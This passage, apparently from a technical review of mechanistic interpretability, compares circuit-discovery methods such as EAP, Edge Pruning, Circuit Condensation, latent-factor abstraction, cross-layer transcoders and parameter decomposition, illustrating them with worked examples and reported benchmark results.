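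Because one backward pass gives the slope at every component, EAP needs only that pass and two forward passes, one on each input, however many connections there are. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate is exact if the output changes in a straight line between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a connection carries z = 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. These are the real and estimated changes for three ways the model's score on the task might depend on z:

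| Score on the task | Real change | EAP's estimate | Estimate from five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| z² | −9 | −18 | −10.8 |
| z or 1, whichever is smaller | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

In the last row, z = 3 is well above the level where z stops making a difference, so the slope there is zero and EAP gives an important connection a score of zero. In the second row, the slope is steepest at the clean value, so EAP's estimate is twice the real effect.

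Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by combining EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The last column of the table was computed this way, with z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. They found that five points were enough in practice, which makes this variant, EAP-IG, up to five times as slow as EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss. EAP can't, because the divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero for every connection.

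EAP's scores can be poor estimates in real models too. On a small transformer that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of corrupting each connection. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits people had found by hand better than ACDC did. As with Asiaee's unit scores, inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then using ACDC on the connections that remain.

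But a circuit that overlaps with a known one may still not work. When Hanna and colleagues tested verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had scored the connection between the input and the first MLP block too low, although the task depends on it. It also kept many attention heads without keeping any connection into them. Removing these useless heads left the circuits with 100 and 200 connections empty.

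EAP-IG avoided this failure, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. But on name completion, when the loss was based on the preference between the two names, circuits from both gradient methods stayed at a faithfulness of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Circuits chosen by actually corrupting each connection got above 0.8.

### Learning which connections to keep

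Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each connection a mask between 0 and 1. For example, a connection with a mask of 0.7 carries 70% of its clean value and 30% of its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the original network's, while a penalty pushes more and more of them towards zero. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

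Training the masks leaves the model's weights fixed, so it is auxiliary training, like distributed alignment search. It takes extra memory because each component may receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model can no longer keep a single residual stream.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on name completion in GPT-2 small, using one H100. All the circuits left out about 96.6% of the connections. A lower KL divergence means that the circuit is more faithful:

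| Method | 200 examples: KL, time | 400 examples: KL, time | 100,000 examples: KL, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 0.88, 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.66, 43 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.22, 49 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Neither ACDC nor EAP did better here than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of about 0.69. EAP is by far the fastest on a small dataset, and extra examples didn't improve its circuit. Edge Pruning's time hardly changes with dataset size because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. The comparison doesn't include EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time and might have done considerably better than EAP.

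On the same task, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as one from ACDC, with about 2.65 times fewer connections. Based on the count of 32,491, that is about 390 connections instead of 1,040.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million connections. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 connections got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 connections got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 connections, and each worked fairly well with the other kind of prompt, so the model seems to use partly the same mechanism in both cases.

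Although the first circuit matched the full model's accuracy, it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the questions. The search also needed 32 H100s. The circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's connections, but that is still a thousand, too many for a person to follow, so the researchers examined only a small region by hand.

### The benchmark's circuit track

These comparisons used different tasks, circuit sizes and measures. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark standardises them, starting with a common formula for faithfulness:

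faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

Here m measures how much more strongly the model predicts the right answer than the corrupted input's answer. Suppose m is 3 in the full model, −1 with every connection corrupted, and 2 in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out a component that works against the right answer, its preference might rise to 3.8 and its faithfulness to 1.2. This may not matter to someone who wants to know what helps the model succeed, but the circuit no longer fully explains the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, one that increases with faithfulness, even above 1, and one that measures how far faithfulness is from 1.

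Both scores average over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method can't benefit from a lucky choice of size. But by the formula, circuits with more than half of the connections make up half of that range, while those with 0.1% to 1% make up less than a hundredth. A method could therefore score well without finding good circuits that are small enough to read.

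Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best. Senthil Kumar summarises the benchmark's results as generally favouring EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues report that, in the shared task later in 2025, it was also particularly effective to combine the results of several methods or to filter out components whose contribution to the behaviour is unstable. Both strategies are meant to select connections in a fixed network more reliably. They don't address the possibility that the network has no small circuit.

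### Why some researchers went back to training

A circuit's size determines which checks are practical. To prove that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary, a researcher has to test every subset of its connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, but one with 400 has about 10¹²⁰. Testing every pair of connections for interactions is easier, but a circuit with 400 connections still needs 79,800 tests, compared with 78 for one with 13.

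Better search may not help if a network spreads a behaviour over hundreds of connections. Training a weight-sparse model from scratch takes a great deal of compute, so some researchers sparsify an existing model instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this for all tasks at once and, according to Senthil Kumar, reports circuits up to 97 times smaller. His method, Circuit Condensation, targets one behaviour at a time.

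### Condensing one behaviour

Circuit Condensation trains a low-rank adapter, which is a small correction to the model's weight matrices. It has only 1 to 2% as many parameters as the model. The stored weights stay fixed, but the model computes with the corrected ones, so this is a form of fine-tuning and not auxiliary training. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the connections that remain with EAP-IG.
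2. Remove the 30% with the lowest scores.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Check the result on separate data. If the circuit or the full adapted model has lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, or if the adapted model has become more than 5% worse at predicting other text, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

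Senthil Kumar tested this on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, with three runs for each combination of model and task. The tasks were name completion, verb agreement, repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, and completing Python documentation. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of the 32 combinations. The largest reduction, 316 times, comes from a single run on the repetition task, while the average was 8.1 times:

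| Task | Average reduction | Connections in the condensed circuit, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 17.7 times | 4 to 169 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1 times | 125 to 1,054 |
| Repetition | 18.2 times | 3 to 404 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times | 3 to 1,877 |

The smallest circuits all come from the two Gemma models, and without those models the average reduction is 5.8 times. In 20 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit still has more than 100 connections. These numbers also aren't comparable with those for Edge Pruning, because Senthil Kumar gives all the attention heads in a layer one shared input, so his version of GPT-2 small has only 2,041 connections.

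When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. The reduction therefore comes mainly from changing the weights, not from searching more carefully. Gradual pruning also matters. For the smallest circuits, it gave 96.5% accuracy, while cutting straight to the final size and then training the adapter for up to 2,000 steps gave about 3%.

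Nineteen of the 96 runs ended with circuits of 13 connections or fewer, small enough for Senthil Kumar to run a stricter check by testing every subset of their connections. Eleven of these circuits contained no smaller circuit that worked. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough.

A typical run took about three hours on one A100. Training the adapter took only about 11% of that time, and scoring connections and checking the results took most of the rest. The training also typically raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each word, by 9%.

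The circuits are also sensitive to the reference values. A documentation circuit with 64 connections in the smaller Gemma model got nothing right when the omitted connections carried their average values instead of their values on the corrupted input. A circuit with three connections explains how the model chooses one argument name over another, given everything else that the corrupted input still provides, but it can't be the whole algorithm for completing documentation.

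### Was the smaller circuit there before?

A toy network shows why it is hard to tell. Suppose two units each carry half of x, so that H1 = 0.5x, H2 = 0.5x and the output is H1 + H2. An adapter changes the first unit to H1 = x and the second to H2 = 0. Here are three tests with x = 4:

| Test | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4 | 4 |
| H2 takes its value from x = 0 | 2 | 4 |
| H1 takes its value from x = 10 | 7 | 10 |

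The adapter changed which routes the network needs, even though the original and adapted networks give the same output on every ordinary input. The original network needs both routes. The adapted network needs only the one through H1, so its circuit lies entirely inside the original's.

Senthil Kumar's evidence from overlap and outputs can't rule this out. Circuits found in the original models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' connections, compared with 8% for random sets of the same size. This shows that the adapter mostly concentrated the behaviour in connections that already scored highly, but the method makes such overlap likely because the first round ranks connections before the adapter has changed the model. The condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of examples, but step 3 trains them to match its outputs.

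Hanna and colleagues give another reason not to rely on overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

Predicting the original model's mistakes is a harder test. Senthil Kumar measured how often each circuit was less confident on an example the original model got wrong than on one the model got right. Guessing would score 0.5. The condensed circuits had a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original models. But the full-sized circuits from the original models scored 0.981, so they still describe those models better than the condensed circuits do.

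A direct test would keep the condensed circuit's connections, switch off the adapter and run the original weights. If the behaviour remained, the small circuit was already sufficient. A related result suggests it often would not remain. For name completion in GPT-2 small, Senthil Kumar cut the circuit found in the original model down to the size of the condensed one, and its accuracy fell to chance in two of three runs. The two circuits did not have exactly the same connections, but the search without an adapter also failed to find comparably small circuits in most other cases.

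Even if this test fails, the adapter may only have strengthened a mechanism that was already there, as it did in the toy network, where H1 carried x from the start. To find out how much the computation has changed, a researcher could run the same interchange interventions in the original and in the full adapted model, with every connection in place, and measure how often their outputs agree. This is IIA with the original network as the high-level model, and it doesn't require knowing what the components mean.

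Senthil Kumar ran a related test on name completion, using the algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small. He swapped the variable assigned to the heads that suppress the repeated name and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. It did in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the larger circuit from the original model, and 64.5% for the original model itself. The algorithm therefore describes the condensed circuit much better than it describes the original model. Removing connections accounts for some of the difference, since the larger circuit scored above the original model without any training. The test can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from removing more connections and how much comes from the adapter.

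The difference matters most for predicting how the original model will behave after a change. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads, which mainly take over when the heads that normally copy the right name stop working. The condensed circuit keeps five of them, while the larger circuit from the original model keeps seven. A researcher who relied on the condensed circuit might therefore overestimate the damage from disabling the main heads.

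## Discovering the high-level model without a prior hypothesis

Researchers looked for a carried one in how Llama and Gemma add two-digit numbers, but every method they tried gave weak results. The low scores were evidence against that hypothesis, but they didn't show what the models do instead. People can propose other hypotheses about addition, but they have no initial hypothesis to test for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

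A discovery method has to produce the high-level variables, the rules that connect them and the alignment map. Several high-level models can fit the same network, so the method also needs assumptions to choose between them. The variables it finds have no names, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for.

### Links that pass through a few factors

Saulus and colleagues assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden quantities, called latent factors. They take this structure from a 2022 method by Lopez and colleagues for learning causal graphs from data.

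Suppose each of 100 neurons influences each of another 100 neurons, which makes 10,000 links. If all this influence passes through one factor, 200 links describe the same pattern, with 100 leading into the factor and 100 leading out. The factor is a candidate for a high-level variable because it contains everything about the first group of neurons that affects the second.

With several factors, let A be the matrix of links between neurons, where A_ij is 1 if neuron i influences neuron j. Let Q_ik be 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and let R_jk be 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. Then

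A_ij = 1 if Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for at least one factor k

This is a Boolean matrix product. It works like ordinary matrix multiplication except that 1 + 1 = 1, because two routes between the same neurons still count as one link.

For example, suppose neuron 1 feeds factor Z1, neuron 2 feeds factor Z2, and neuron 3 feeds both. Z1 feeds neurons 4 and 5, and Z2 feeds neurons 5 and 6. These are the resulting links:

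| From | To neuron 4 | To neuron 5 | To neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing the number of links is easy in an ordinary network. Every neuron in a fully connected layer feeds every neuron in the next, so a single factor between the two layers reproduces the whole pattern of links. Reproducing the neurons' values is much harder. In the experiments of Saulus and colleagues, a factor is a single number, and the neurons it feeds must be predictable from that number and any other factors that feed them. If a layer passes on 20 independent quantities, one such factor can't replace them.

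### Why the factors form an abstraction

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system works through factors, and no noise enters the factors directly, then the factors form a causal abstraction of the system. The alignment map calculates each factor from the neurons that feed it.

To see how interventions carry over, suppose a factor Z1 is the sum of two neurons, X1 and X2. Z1 feeds two more neurons, X3 = 2·Z1 and X4 = Z1 + 1, and these feed a second factor, Z2 = X3 + X4. Substituting for X3 and X4 gives the high-level rule Z2 = 3·Z1 + 1, which leaves out the neurons. With X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, Z1 is 3 and Z2 is 10.

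If we set X3 to 10, X4 is still 4 in the detailed model, so Z2 becomes 14. In the high-level model, the rule for Z2 changes to Z2 = Z1 + 11, which also gives 14. Fixing one neuron is therefore a soft intervention at the high level, meaning that it changes the rule for a high-level variable instead of fixing the variable's value.

The theorem holds for every probability distribution over the inputs. This avoids the problem Beckers and Halpern found in the original definition of an exact transformation, where a convenient choice of probabilities could hide a mismatch. But the theorem assumes a system that already has factors, and it doesn't show that any trained network has them.

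### Anchors

A method with access only to neurons has to recover the factors from data, but different sets of factors can produce the same links. For instance, we could split one factor into two that together have the same effect, without changing anything about the neurons.

Saulus and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every factor has anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron that only that factor feeds. In the table, Z1 has neuron 1 as an in-anchor and neuron 4 as an out-anchor. Anchors can be identified from the matrix because an in-anchor's row contains no smaller row, and an out-anchor's column contains no smaller column. Row 3 contains rows 1 and 2, but rows 1 and 2 contain no other row, so neurons 1 and 2 must be the in-anchors. Row 1 then shows which neurons Z1 feeds.

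If every factor has both kinds of anchor, only one set of factors fits the matrix, apart from the order in which we number them. The factors are then identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. (Recovering the matrix itself from data takes further assumptions, such as that no hidden cause affects several neurons.)

The values of the factors are harder to determine. If we multiplied Z1 by ten and divided it by ten wherever a neuron uses it, no neuron's activation would change. In general, any reversible relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons and has an out-anchor, only its scale and offset remain undetermined.

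Constructive abstraction requires each neuron to belong to one high-level variable. The anchor assumption is weaker because it allows most neurons to feed several factors. Saulus and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for large networks, where some neurons may contribute to just one concept. But it fails in the small network that stores two inputs at an angle of 20 degrees. Each of that network's two neurons carries part of both inputs, so neither input has an in-anchor. Distributed alignment search can handle this network, but it requires a prior hypothesis about the high-level model.

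### Tests on simulated systems

To find factors in practice, Saulus and colleagues train a model to predict each neuron's activation from the factors that feed it. Gradient descent adjusts the links and the rules together, while constraints prevent loops, require anchors and limit the number of links. The researcher chooses the number of factors.

The first test used simulated systems with known factors. The score is the average correlation between each true factor and its matched learned factor, so 1 is perfect. Across 13 kinds of system with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the score averaged 0.83. In each system, the rules into the factors, the rules out of them, or both were linear.

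An average of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because randomly rotating the true factors, which mixes them together, still gives a score of 0.64 to 0.70. These are the results for six of the settings:

| System | Variables, factors | Learned factors | True factors after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In layers, no noise | 16, 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| In layers, no noise | 64, 6 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
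| No layers, no noise | 16, 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| No layers, no noise | 64, 6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| No layers, noise | 16, 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| No layers, noise | 64, 6 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The method beat the rotated factors in every row, although the difference in the third row is small compared with the variation between systems. When the rules into and out of the factors were both non-linear, the score fell to about 0.63. This fall is expected in theory, because the learned factors may be distorted versions of the true ones. With a measure that allows for such distortions, the scores were 0.70 and 0.79.

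The model scored almost as well without interventions in its training data, which is encouraging for work on networks. With linear rules, 64 variables and 6 factors, it scored 0.83 without them, and 0.85 when the training data included interventions and the researchers tested it on new ones.

### A network that checks divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person would check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3.

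The researchers recorded the 96 neurons on 200,000 ordinary runs. They also made 48,000 runs in which they replaced one neuron's activation with a value it had taken on another input. They then fitted three factors and compared them with concepts that might be relevant, using divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. For each concept, the table gives the score of the best-matching factor:

| Concept | Linear correlation | Measure that includes non-linear relations |
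|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The networks seem to represent whether the number is even. The evidence for the other concepts is much weaker. Evenness and divisibility by 6 have a correlation of 0.45, so a factor that correlates with evenness at 0.80 would correlate with divisibility by 6 at about 0.36 without representing it separately. The sum of the digits scored hardly better than divisibility by 5.

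With the non-linear measure, the paper reports an average of 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the scores for individual concepts, because three factors can match at most three concepts, and the three highest scores average 0.58.

Saulus and colleagues report scores but describe this part of the study as qualitative, because nobody knows which algorithm the networks learned. A low score for divisibility by 3 could mean that the method missed it or that the networks use a shortcut that works only below one million. The scores are also correlations, like a probe's. The researchers leave for later work a test of whether changing a factor changes the network's answer as the high-level model predicts.

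The method found the factors without a hypothesis, but people supplied the list of concepts used to name them. It also requires auxiliary training. For each of these 96-neuron networks, the researchers fitted 60 models with different settings, each for up to 50,000 passes through the data. They leave open how to scale up the method and what happens if the researcher chooses the wrong number of factors.

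### Methods that need the answer or the outcome in advance

Many other methods for learning abstractions learn only the map between two levels. Saulus and colleagues list four such papers from 2023 to 2025, whose methods all need data or probability distributions from both the detailed model and the high-level one. In science, both may realistically be available because two research groups may have measured the same system at different scales. For a neural network, data from the high-level model usually exist only if someone has already written that model down.

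A method may also leave the choice of variables to an analyst. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a data scientist groups three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". Claims are approved 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% under the other, so "cheap" has no single effect. Xia and Bareinboim therefore treat choosing "cheap" as a random choice between the two plans. If one company sells the better plan to 80% of its cheap-plan customers and another sells it to 20%, claims on cheap plans are approved 74% of the time at the first company and 26% at the second. The theory lets the analyst use such a variable, but not discover that a better grouping exists.

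The method in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) requires the user to specify only the outcome. It starts with a simulation and a quantity to explain, such as the speed of the centre of mass of several weights joined by springs. Many forces act on the weights, but this speed depends only on the total force. Pushing one weight with a force of 3 has the same effect on the speed as pushing three weights with a force of 1 each for the same time. The method should therefore reduce all the forces to one high-level cause.

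It learns this from shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable without cutting it off from its causes. Training fits weighted sums of the variables, and matching sums of the shifts, so that the small model predicts how the outcome changes.

A neural network's output is an obvious choice of outcome, so the method could in principle find directions in a layer that affect it. But the method assumes a high-level model in which a few independent causes directly affect the outcome. A chain of steps, such as adding two digits and then adding a third to the result, doesn't fit that form. Kekić and colleagues tested the method on toy and mechanical systems, so how well it would work on a trained network is unknown.

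### Transcoders and the graphs built from them

The most widely used way to obtain variables from a language model without a hypothesis is to train a substitute for part of the network. A transcoder, which substitutes for an MLP block, learns to produce the block's output from the same input. It uses a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise.

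Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Let a_m be the feature activations at layer m, and let D_mn be the matrix that translates them into a contribution at layer n. The substitute for the MLP output at layer n is then

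ŷ_n = D_1n·a_1 + D_2n·a_2 + … + D_nn·a_n

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_n and the real output, and a penalty keeps most features at zero. The language model's own weights don't change.

The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models:

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
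|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong, as well as easy ones where it was at least 80% confident. Even allowing for the missing easy prompts, the substitute clearly doesn't fully reproduce the original model.

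To study one prompt, they therefore calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

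With these parts fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the later feature's input is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows the effects as arrows from the prompt through the features to the output.

### An algorithm for addition that few people would guess

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "36+59=". Some features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and activate features for sums that end in 5. Others respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and activate features for sums near 92. Together, these two sets of sum features lead to the answer 95.

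This may explain why researchers had trouble finding a carried 1 in other models. If Llama and Gemma also combine a last digit with an approximate total, they may have no separate variable for it. Testing only for the algorithm taught in school would not reveal this other method.

The researchers checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98. That answer keeps the 9 from the approximate total and takes its last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the two separate paths than for any exact account of how Haiku calculates the last digit.

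A broader test compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the real effect of removing the first feature, and the rank correlation was 0.72. Another test made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, and a larger transcoder made the errors in size worse.

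These interventions have limits too. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed in the experiments on single prompts, so those experiments could miss effects that work by changing where the model attends. In at least one case study, they also chose, for each intervention, the range of layers that suppressed the answer most.

A cross-layer feature can also hide steps in the original model's computation. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaces them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, an intervention halfway along the chain will have effects that the graph doesn't predict.

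### Who names the features, and what training them costs

Researchers can build an attribution graph without first proposing an algorithm, but they do much of the interpretation by hand. Even after automatic pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues label each feature by reading texts that activate it, then group features that play the same role, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough. The final diagram is the high-level model, so the model depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

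Labeling features would be harder for protein folding. People can label a feature for sums that end in 5 because they already know what a sum is, but features that correspond to no known property of proteins might predict the output well and still mean nothing to anyone.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. To find a more general circuit, the researchers looked at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the connections made sense once they included only the features active on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Without such a restriction, many of the strongest weights connect features that are never active together.

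Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can involve "significant up-front cost and effort", spread over all the prompts that researchers later study. A rough estimate for a model like Alpaca, with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, shows why. Each feature needs one vector to read from the residual stream and an average of 16.5 vectors to write to later layers, so a million features would have about 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model itself. At 16 bytes per parameter, as in the earlier estimate for IIT, training would need about 1,150 GB of memory, or at least 15 H100s. Separate transcoders for each layer would need only about 8 billion parameters for the same number of features.

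Other researchers can skip training transcoders if someone has already trained them for the network they are studying. The library *circuit-tracer* builds graphs from pre-trained transcoders and lets users change features to test a circuit. Anthropic has used these open tools on two small public models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into parts, whereas transcoders describe the network using units it doesn't have. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the main requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple.

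*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into parts that each read one direction in the layer's input and write one direction in its output. For example, suppose a layer takes x and y and computes 2x + y and x + 3y. One part can read x and write (2, 1), and another can read y and write (1, 3). When x = 5 and y = 0, the second part contributes nothing, so we can remove it for that input, but we need both parts when both numbers matter.

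A matrix can be split into many more parts than it has rows or columns, so many different sets of parts add up to the original weights. Training optimizes for a set in which only a few parts are necessary on any one input and the others can be removed in any combination.

Trying every combination is impossible, so the older method used random ones, reducing each supposedly unnecessary part by a random amount. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that causes the largest error. Suppose two supposedly unnecessary parts add 4 and −4 to the same output. Keeping both or removing both leaves the output unchanged. Keeping a random share of each gives a typical error of about 1.6, while keeping one and removing the other gives an error of 4. With 100 such pairs, random shares give a typical error of about 16, while the worst combination gives 400. Gupta and colleagues dealt with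 similar hidden cancellations in their test networks by intervening on unaligned units during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the new method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the parts it found were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts. A single concept was also less likely to split into several narrow features.

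The method also works on attention layers, which the transcoder graphs don't explain. Many of the parts it found are spread across several attention heads. For example, two parts in one layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which helps the model distinguish different uses of "it". A search that treats each head as a unit could miss a computation like this.

As with transcoders, people have to interpret the variables, though they don't choose them. The researchers used an automated system to label parts and studied selected circuits by hand, including one for closing brackets and one for choosing between pronouns such as "his" and "her".

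The original weights stay fixed, but the decomposition still takes substantial training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each part has 8,192 parameters. If there are more parts than rows, as the method allows, the decomposition has more than twice as many parameters as the original matrix.

An intervention on a part is easier to relate to the original network than an intervention on a transcoder feature, because removing the part means subtracting it from the real weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to rewrite by hand the model's computation involved in predicting emotions, and the change had the intended effect. They call this a proof of concept. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they add that searching for the worst combination seemed important for finding the parts that really matter on a prompt, which they think casts some doubt on subnetworks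 found by other methods.

If the output survives these removals, the remaining parts are enough to produce it, but this doesn't show what a necessary part represents. For the pair that detects "it" followed by a verb, a researcher could record each part's value on a sentence that contains the phrase, insert those values into a run on a sentence that doesn't, and check whether the model then behaves as if the second sentence contained it. That would be an interchange intervention on a variable that nobody had to propose in advance.
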